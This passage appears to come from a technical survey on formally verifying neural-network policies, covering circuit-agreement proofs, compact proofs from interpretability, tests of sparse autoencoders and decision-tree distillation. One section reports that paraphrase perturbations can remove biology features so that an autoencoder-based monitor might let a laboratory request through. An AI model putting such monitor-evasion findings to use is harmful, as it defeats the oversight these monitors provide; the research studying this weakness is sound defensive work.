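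For example, let *d* be 0.3, and let the taxi's circuit give 2.1 for east and 1.2 for north. The gap of 0.9 exceeds 2*d*, which is 0.6. The network's output is at least 1.8 for east and at most 1.5 for north, so it also ranks east above north. If the circuit gave 1.6 for north, the gap would be only 0.5, and the network's outputs could be 1.8 for east and 1.9 for north. To prove that the policy drives east throughout R, an engineer has to show that east leads each of the other five actions by more than 0.6 in the circuit for every input in R.

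The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the two errors have opposite signs. If the circuit leaves out a neuron that adds 0.3 to every output, *d* is 0.3, but none of the gaps change. Bounding the error in the gap directly avoids this overestimate. Research on compressed networks makes a similar distinction. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines equivalence between networks in two ways: the first requires their outputs to be close, and the second requires only that the same output is largest. A deterministic policy needs only the second. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on the network's confidence, so that a proof can cover large parts of the input space instead of small areas around chosen inputs.

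Proving that the circuit agrees with the network involves the whole network, so it would usually be easier to prove directly that the network selects east. The circuit adds information about structure by identifying neurons that are enough to produce the decision in R.

The argument covers only decisions made inside R. Suppose R contains speeds between 19 and 21 metres per second, and both the circuit and the network brake there. If the car has slowed to 16 a second later, the proof no longer applies. To cover a whole run, R has to contain every state the policy can reach. If the circuit selects the network's action in all of these states, every PCTL formula gives the same verdict for both. A single disagreement can invalidate this guarantee, because it may lead the circuit into states where nobody has compared the two.

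### Four grades of minimality

The whole network trivially agrees with itself, so a circuit is informative only if it omits some components. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality and illustrate them with the earlier XOR network (v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0, with output x₂). A removed component counts as 0.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks agreement | All six components |
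| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks agreement | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks agreement | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components agrees | v₁ |

Each grade implies the ones above it. The paper gives the circuit v₁ to v₅ as an example that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The whole network is a better example of the weakest grade, because removing v₆ has no effect.

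The basic search is a greedy algorithm that starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the whole network. This takes one proof per component. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of proofs can then grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search needs about log₂ *n* proofs for *n* components but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

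In the XOR network, the greedy algorithm removes v₆ and then cannot remove any of the other five components, whatever order it uses. It could reach v₁ alone only by removing components in pairs. This happens because the test of agreement is not monotonic. Under a monotonic test, a circuit that passes would still pass after gaining components, but here v₁ passes alone and fails together with v₂.

With a monotonic test, the greedy result is always subset-minimal. Suppose the result contained a component *c* and a smaller circuit that passes without *c*. When the algorithm tried to remove *c*, the remaining components included that smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed too, and the algorithm would have removed *c*.

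Hadad and colleagues prove that their three-copy test is monotonic if the region for *z* contains the region for *x* and every mixture of activations from different inputs is one that a single input can produce. The second condition is very demanding. In the XOR network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so no input produces v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0. In a network with several layers, the earlier activations determine the later ones, which rules out most mixtures.

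An engineer could avoid this condition by letting every outside neuron vary independently over an interval, computed layer by layer with interval arithmetic. The test is then monotonic, because the intervals already include any value that a newly added neuron computes. However, the test is also stricter, and the circuits are larger. In the XOR network, any outside component that can be 0 or 1 could flip the output, so the smallest circuit that passes is v₁ to v₅, which the greedy algorithm also finds.

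Monotonicity also allows a search for the smallest circuit without testing every circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the whole network makes the test fail. Every circuit that passes must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest selection that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. Bassan and colleagues used the same relation for input features in their reversed method. Suppose that neurons A and B can replace each other and that neuron E has no substitute. The smallest blocking sets are then {A, B} and {E}, and the smallest circuits are {A, E} and {B, E}, so even cardinal minimality, the strictest grade, may not single out one circuit.

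### Sampled and proved circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and on a version of TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. For each network, they drew at least 100 batches of three test images that the network handled well and searched for one circuit per batch.

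Both searches used the greedy algorithm and set activations outside the circuit to zero. The sampling search tested each removal only on the three images. The proving search required agreement throughout a box around each image, in which every pixel could change by up to ε. Hadad and colleagues used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the sampling search also agreed throughout these boxes.

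| Network | Components | Sampled: average size | Sampled: agree throughout | Sampled: time | Proved: average size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases that the verifier could not settle in time. All the proved circuits agreed with the whole network throughout because the search keeps only removals that the verifier has certified. The informative results are that the proved circuits were not much larger than those found by sampling and took thousands of times longer to find. The sampling search was a weak baseline because it used no perturbed images. Testing each removal on a few hundred perturbed copies might have caught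 many of the failures in seconds, though without a proof.

The proved circuits are close in size to the sampled ones only when the boxes are small. When Hadad and colleagues increased ε for MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the proved circuits grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits agreed with the whole network throughout the box. For TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the proved circuits. Proofs over larger boxes may therefore be of little use for identifying which parts of the network matter, because the proved circuit is nearly the whole network.

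Circuits found by setting the outside neurons to zero passed the patching test in 58.0% of cases for MNIST and 57.1% for TaxiNet. Those found by using average activations instead passed in 55.7% and 63.3%. The proved MNIST circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zeroing and 19.2 for average activations. Their small size is understandable because *z* came from a small box around *x*, so the outside neurons kept nearly their normal values. When the box grew from 0.005 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2.

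The main results for the classifiers do not support the 2*d* argument, because the tolerance applied only to the correct class's output and another class's output could rise by any amount. Hadad and colleagues also ran the MNIST search with a tolerance of 4.0 on every output. The proved circuits then averaged 28.1 neurons, and the argument would work only when one class led by more than 8. Another version required the circuit to preserve at least half of the network's lead over the runner-up, and its circuits averaged only 12.0 neurons. This version is the most promising for a policy, but it would have to cover every alternative action rather than only the runner-up.

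To study minimality, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons for each of 50 MNIST images, which required thousands of proofs per image. If the test is monotonic, these sets give a lower limit on the size of any circuit that passes. No greedy circuit was smaller than its limit, and some matched it.

Even a circuit of minimum size can be hard to understand. Each first-layer neuron of the MNIST network has 784 incoming weights, so a circuit with only six of these neurons contains more than 4,700 weights. The traffic-sign circuits keep about 62% of the filters. Each circuit is proved for one batch of three images, so 100 batches can produce 100 different circuits. Hadad and colleagues examined one pair of circuits for a picture of a bird. The proved circuit had an extra filter that responded strongly to the lower part of the image, where most of the perturbation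 was. They treat this as an exploratory observation. A proof of agreement doesn't show what the neurons in a circuit represent, so someone still has to work that out.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The XOR network has two circuits with no component in common. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens in trained networks, using networks small enough to search completely. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit as a network of its own. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. On average, the neurons in each of the 85 circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations.

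Many of the 85 circuits presumably contain one another, so counting them all overstates how much they disagree. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

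The same thing happens at a larger scale in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. It found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every example.

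This agreement is weaker than closeness of outputs because it concerns only a choice between two names. Removing one circuit's 1,158 connections from GPT-2 also lowered accuracy to 46%, although nearly all of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the other circuit works alone but not alongside the rest of the damaged network. The second possibility would be a failure of monotonicity like the one in the XOR network.

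Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, suggest that differences between circuits may be superficial. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who deliberately made their circuits differ, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search. Such a search may keep finding the same core even if other circuits exist.

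Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the evaluation method can hide such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only those the search selected. In their experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Another response is to prove that the search is stable. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs any search method many times on random subsets of the examples, keeps the components that nearly every run selects, and leaves the unstable ones undecided. If each run drops each example with probability 0.9, and a component must appear in more than 90% of runs, the paper's formula guarantees, with a chosen statistical confidence, that adding, deleting or replacing up to four examples will not change the decision about that component. The guarantee covers only how one search method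 responds to changes in its examples. It does not establish that the circuit agrees with the network, and a different method could return a different stable circuit.

A stricter patching test can rule out some alternatives. In the patching test of Hadad and colleagues, all outside activations come from the same *z*. Both v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ pass it, because the outside components cancel for every *z*. The stricter test lets each outside neuron vary independently. Suppose two circuits with no hidden neurons in common both pass this test, and one runs on *x* while the other runs on *z* in the same network. Since each circuit passes whatever the other does, the outputs must be within *d* of both N(x) and N(z), so N(x) and N(z) can differ by at most 2*d*. If the taxi's outputs change by more than that between a full tank and an empty one, two entirely separate circuits cannot both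 pass. Two circuits that share a few neurons and differ in the rest still could.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it can be useful for prediction and control without being the only one. For safety, the answer depends on how the engineer uses the circuit. One certified circuit is enough to show that certain neurons suffice for the taxi to refuel, even if other circuits exist. But deleting a circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour may fail, because another circuit may still produce it. Freezing a circuit while retraining the other weights is also risky, because the neurons outside it may then take values that the patching proof did not cover. Calling a circuit "the" safety mechanism implies that the policy depends on it and on nothing else. Supporting that claim requires disabling the circuit and searching for alternatives.

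### Circuits in trained policies

Hadad and colleagues did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) comes close to describing a circuit in such a policy, a network that plays Sokoban. Bush and colleagues had used probes to read plans from a Sokoban policy. Taufeeque and colleagues trace the plans to particular channels, each standing for one direction. A high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The weights between channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. At obstacles, negative values spread back along the plan and erase its last steps, so that another route can form.

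This account is much easier to understand than a list of 16 neurons, but Taufeeque and colleagues call it partial and do not claim to prove it. A verifier could test whether the path channels alone reproduce the policy's moves, but because the network is recurrent, the proof would have to include a copy of it for every step of computation. For larger policies, even ordinary patching takes a lot of computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), an interpretability study of models that control robots, explains that researchers estimate patching effects from gradients because testing each component scales poorly.

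The taxi would be a good place to start because it has few enough reachable states to check them all without a verifier. An engineer could run a candidate circuit on each of the 252 states, setting the neurons outside the circuit to their activations from every one of those states in turn, which makes 63,504 combinations. A greedy search through 64 hidden neurons would take about four million runs of a very small network. If the resulting circuit chose the same action as the network in every combination, the model checker's verdict on the policy would apply exactly to the circuit.

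## Proofs that rest on an interpretation of the network

A verifier can check a network without any account of how it works, but it may have to go through an enormous number of cases. Someone who knows how the network computes its answer may be able to skip most of them. For example, if an engineer can show that the taxi network's output does not depend on the passenger's location when fuel is low, a proof that the taxi then drives to the station needs one case for all passenger locations instead of one for each. Proofs can also be used to test explanations, since an account of a network that yields only a long or weak proof is probably incomplete.

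### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), is the main study of this idea. (Jason Gross is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from different random starts. Each network receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. The average accuracy was 99.92%, and they aimed to prove a lower bound on it.

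Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken interpretation can therefore lower the bound but cannot make it false. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million), which gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

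To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the networks find the largest number. Apart from some small terms for the order of the numbers, the output for the sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

w₁B(t₁) + w₂B(t₂) + w₃B(t₃) + w₄B(t₄) + D(t₄).

B(t) is a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer, and D(t₄) is a further contribution from the last number. The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1, and each is proportional to e^score, where the score depends on the number. On average, the score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by 1. For nearly every number *t*, the largest value in B(t) is the one for the answer *t*. The network thus gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output.

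The sequence 20, 19, 19, 19 is a hard case. The weight on 20 is 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or about 53%, so the copying step only narrowly favours 20.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The program in the "cubic" proof checks far fewer sequences. It checks only those with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst order for each. This is enough because the output is a weighted average. For the sequence 20, 5, 12, 9, for example, the lead of 20 over any other answer lies between its leads for 20, 5, 5, 9 and 20, 12, 12, 9, so if the network is right on both of those, it is right on the original.

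Shorter proofs have to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since the scores depend mainly on the size of each number, the program can group all numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for the group. It also bounds different parts of the output separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. Suppose one part contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minima, 0 and −10, add up to −10 because they occur at different values of *y*. If an interpretation shows that a part varies mainly with *y*, the program can move that part's average for each *y* into the other part before taking the minima. Without this step, the average bound for the basic sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

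| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified scores and D | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Cheapest treatment of scores and D | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The last three proofs use the most interpretation, but they save no operations over the basic sub-cubic proof at this size. The work on the simplified parts would, however, grow more slowly with network size. The cubic proof already achieves most of the saving, and it relies more on how attention works in any such network than on what these networks learned. The table is therefore only moderate evidence that understanding a particular network shortens proofs about it.

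There is better evidence that the quality of an interpretation affects the bound. Some of the proofs replace the 64-by-64 table of scores with a single column multiplied by a single row. With these proofs, Jason Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks whose scores fit this simplification more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

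The method is most useful where checking every input is infeasible. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof took less than two minutes. It guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with the 99.5% estimated by sampling.

These guarantees are still far too weak for most safety formulas. A bound of 95.3% allows an error rate of 4.7% per decision, while the earlier limit of 1% over 1,000 steps allowed only about 0.001%. The bound also applies to average accuracy over random sequences. A policy's inputs come from the states it visits, so an engineer would have to bound the errors in those states.

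### Why small unexplained errors accumulate

The table of scores is a product of four matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error, but computing the table takes many operations. When Jason Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee on accuracy was useless.

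A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, here of 32 terms. If the terms contain errors of equal size with random signs, the errors mostly cancel, and the total error is about √32 ≈ 5.7 times a single error. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and the total is 32 times a single error, about 5.7 times the typical total. Multiplying four matrices takes three such steps, so the worst-case error can be about 5.7³, or 180, times the typical one.

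A proof that rules out the worst case must give a reason why the errors cancel, and Jason Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short one. They suggest estimating the typical error instead. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) similarly expect the theory of neural networks to favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Relying on typical-case estimates would weaken a safety guarantee, because they may be badly wrong on a few rare inputs, and those may be the ones that lead to an accident.

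### Deciding between two explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks receive two ways of reordering five objects and must return the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in turn. There are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for such networks.

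Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. Groups of neurons encode a set of points in space, such as five evenly spaced points, and each reordering permutes the points. In an idealised network built this way, the correct answer leads the others by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs. Their program computes this margin and bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network is also correct. This is the same argument used to extend a circuit's chosen action to the whole network.

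The program ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations. This supports their own explanation, although a better proof might get a useful bound from the earlier ones. For the other 55% of networks, it is unclear whether the explanation is wrong or the bound is loose.

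Unlike those two studies, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers a ReLU layer inside a transformer. The networks it examines add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier studies had explained the rest of these networks but treated the ReLU layer as a black box. In Wu and colleagues' summary of the new explanation, the neurons together approximate an integral numerically, which makes it possible to bound the error in linear time.

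*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any account of how a network works, because the bound measures the account's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity. It adds that useful bounds generally require such an account. The cubic proof is a partial exception, since its bound is good even though it uses very little interpretation.

### Testing every step of an interpretation

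A compact proof certifies the network's answers but does not check that each step of the interpretation matches a step in the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four axioms for checking this match. It treats an interpretation as a program with one step for each component of the network. For the taxi, the early layers might compute whether fuel is low, and the later layers might compute an action from that result and the taxi's location.

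Comparing the two requires a translation in each direction. A function α reads symbols such as "fuel is low" from the activations, as a probe does, and a function γ turns symbols back into activations. Each axiom requires agreement on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The symbols read from the network after each step, and those the interpretation computes from the original input |
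| Component equivalence | The same, except that the interpretation performs only the latest step, starting from symbols read from the network |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output, and its output when the interpretation replaces every step so far |
| Component replaceability | The network's output, and its output when the interpretation replaces one step |

If t₁ and t₂ are the network's first two components and h₁ and h₂ are the matching steps of the interpretation, prefix equivalence after two steps means

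α₂(t₂(t₁(x))) = h₂(h₁(α₀(x))).

Component equivalence replaces the right-hand side with h₂(α₁(t₁(x))), so an error in h₁ no longer affects the comparison. Checking components alone can therefore miss errors that accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole interpretation could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of modular addition had tested the components of its interpretation one at a time but not chained together.

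The main example is a transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause is an "or" of two terms. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the interpretation, the first block turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to particular assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula, and the output is "solvable" if any of them is active.

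Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is on if the formula is satisfied by any assignment on that neuron's list. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that turn a neuron off. The error rates, given as upper limits with 95% confidence, were:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
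| Changes the network's output | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately than the trees but reproduce the output better, so they would have scored higher on a test of outputs alone. Both descriptions also depend on γ giving a neuron an activation of 2 whenever it counts as on, which only requires an activation above 0.5. Without this boost, the share of changed outputs rises to 13.5% for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. How strongly a neuron fires evidently affects the output, but neither description includes it.

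The axioms also do not fully specify when two internal states count as equal. In the modular addition network, Palumbo and colleagues treated states of one component as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, and found an error of at most 0.03%. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the error was 100%. They acknowledge that the first, more lenient definition makes the test a weaker check of the network's internal behaviour.

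These checks are statistical, so they have the same limits as test scores for probes. For the first block of the formula network, 80,000 test formulas produced no mismatches, so the error rate is below about 0.004% with 95% confidence.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody has a comparably complete account of a large language model. Researchers usually read a replacement network instead. A language model keeps a vector *h* for each token (a word or part of a word), and each of its blocks adds to this vector, partly through a small feed-forward network called the MLP. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the vector:

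SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

A transcoder has the same form but learns to imitate the MLP, whose input is h′:

TC(h′) = W_dec φ(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h′).

Here φ is ReLU or a similar function, and the entries of φ(…) are the features. There are many more features than entries in *h*, but training keeps most features at zero for any given input. In the layer of GPT-2 that Ladner and Althoff studied most closely, *h* has 768 entries and the autoencoder has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it. In the earlier example of superposition, where two neurons represented three facts, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for each fact.

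An explanation based on these features applies to the model only if the replacement computes nearly the same thing. Ladner and Althoff tested this with three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a target word, and having a language model rewrite the sentence. The table shows the overlap of the 20 most active autoencoder features, averaged over layers:

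| Model | One synonym | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2, an overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means fewer than five. The transcoder was more stable than the autoencoder for GPT-2 but less stable for Gemma 2.

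These figures, and the earlier 0.27 for GPT-2's worst layer, come from searching a box of activations rather than directly from reworded sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence and built the box from the lowest and highest value of each entry. They then searched the box for the point that changed the features most. Many points in this 768-dimensional box may not correspond to any sentence.

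The same applies to the paper's most striking example, a request about culturing a sample in a laboratory. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 concerned biology, and all four dropped out of the top eight after the attack, so a monitor that relied on them could have let the request through. They dropped out at a point found by the search. The paper attributes this to replacing a word such as "someone" with "somebody", but it does not report that the new sentence removes the features.

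### The verified gap

A replacement can have stable features and still be unfaithful to the model. If its most active features never changed, it would pass every paraphrase test but explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the difference between the replacement and the model. For an autoencoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that no entry of *h* − SAE(*h*) exceeds δ in absolute value anywhere in the box. An attack gives a lower bound on δ, and a verifier proves an upper bound.

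In the second layer of GPT-2 (layer 1, counting from 0), the proved limit for the autoencoder was typically below 1, which is about as much as paraphrasing can change the model's own vector. The gap was much larger in later layers. The lower limits rose too, so a loose proof does not fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the median proved bound by about 90%, to about 50. That is still large compared with the typical box, which extended only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest direction. The bound was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences.

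Retraining made the bound worse close to the original sentence. In separate tests with boxes of fixed size, it lowered the median bound by 70% when each entry could change by up to 0.1, but nearly tripled the bound, from 11 to 30, when each entry could change by only 0.01. The retrained autoencoder had about 14 active features instead of 74, which makes it easier to read, but Ladner and Althoff warn that a replacement with too few features may leave out something unsafe entirely.

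Even after retraining, only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features were provably kept. A feature counts as provably kept if fewer than 20 others can exceed its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. The remaining features may also have stayed in the top 20, but the verifier could not prove it.

Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases changed its prediction. A faithful replacement's features should change when the model's computation changes. To separate this from instability caused by the replacement, one could compare features only on real paraphrases that leave GPT-2's prediction nearly unchanged. Large feature changes on those paraphrases would be better evidence against the replacement, although GPT-2 may also reach the same prediction in a different way.

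Because the boxes come from sampled paraphrases at each layer, the proofs do not yet combine into a proof about the whole model. Combining them would require showing that every output of one block lies inside the next block's box. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in layer 6. Larger boxes would loosen the bounds, so they suggest retraining the model as well as its replacements.

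### The dispute over provable safety

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more radical use of interpretation. In their plan, a neural network learns an algorithm during training, automated interpretability tools extract it as ordinary code, and a prover shows that the code meets a specification. Finding the code and the proof might require a powerful AI system, but nobody would need to trust that system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it.

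Compact proofs support part of this plan, because they remain valid even if the interpretation behind them is wrong. Running the extracted code instead of the network would also avoid accumulating errors, since the proof would be about the code, which would only have to perform well enough to be useful.

The doubtful step is extracting a program from the network. Jason Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and others that automatically turns networks into programs, but only very small networks. They also note that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer. Supporters can reply that AI systems may soon write such proofs themselves, but a network might still contain no short program to extract.

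Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in 2024. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. Many of the most serious risks from AI involve people and other living things, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Dickson therefore does not expect strong guarantees about AI systems acting in the physical world any time soon.

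Dickson's objection has little force when a requirement concerns only software, for example that a program never issues a certain command without authorisation, because the model can then be nearly exact. A weaker reply is that engineers already build bridges using approximate models and safety margins, and a model checker can similarly compute the worst case over a range of probabilities. But choosing a margin requires some idea of how wrong the model could be, which is much easier to estimate for steel than for human behaviour.

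The objection seems right for policies that act in the world, but it applies to every verdict in the earlier sections, not just to proofs based on interpretation. If someone extracted the sepsis policy as readable code and proved that the code matched the network, the 87.51% survival probability would still depend on the hospital records behind the patient model. The proof would make failures easier to trace, though, because if a policy with a correct proof harmed patients more often than the proof allowed, the fault would have to lie in the patient model, the specification or the machine running the code.

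## Policies built or replaced so that the formula can be read against them

Tegmark and Omohundro propose ultimately replacing the network with readable code extracted from it. This may never work for large models, but for small control tasks a decision tree can replace the network. The tree tests named quantities such as the fuel level, so a formula about fuel can refer to the same quantities, and a violation can be traced to particular branches. Researchers have also replaced networks with finite-state machines, used verified programs to control them, routed their decisions through a layer of named concepts, and trained them together with a function used to prove them safe.

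### Copying the network into a decision tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether fuel is below 4, and follows a branch according to the answer until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. Good trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, so engineers usually train a network and then teach a tree to copy it, which is called distillation. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced:

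1. Run the network, and record its action in each state it visits.
2. Fit a tree to the records, giving more weight to states where a bad action would cost more.
3. Run the tree, and label each state it visits with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these records to the old ones, and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the best tree.

Step 3 is needed because a tree's small mistakes take it to states that the network never visits. The weight of a state *s* is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's expected reward from *s* and Q(s, a) is its expected reward if it takes action *a* first. The weight is near zero on an open stretch of the taxi's grid, but large when the taxi has two units of fuel left and the gas station is around the corner. These values measure reward, so an accident that does not reduce the reward gets no weight. If a model of the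 environment is available, an engineer could use each action's failure probability instead.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum for their tasks, and the half-cheetah tree lost about 4%. Without the weights, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to match the network on Atari Pong.

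In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree and the ball's motion as linear constraints and used a solver to check whether the ball could ever get past. Although the tree had a perfect score in its test games, the solver found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The researchers traced this failure to a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and they corrected it by adding a node at the top. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The new node changes the action only in that region, as a repair to one of ReachECO's cells would, so it avoids the side effects of changing a network's weights.

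The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they could only compute how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed.

A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

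### A team of drones

*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, combine distillation with PCTL checking for drones that send each other messages. Five drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. The method has four steps:

1. Compute 50 features from each drone's observations and messages, such as its distance to the nearest target.
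2. Distil each drone's network into a tree. The trees chose the network's action in 97.9% of test states, compared with 78.2% for trees that received the raw observations.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, using only tests that PRISM can compute from the model's variables.
4. Compute the collision probability for each pair of drones, and add up the results for all ten pairs.

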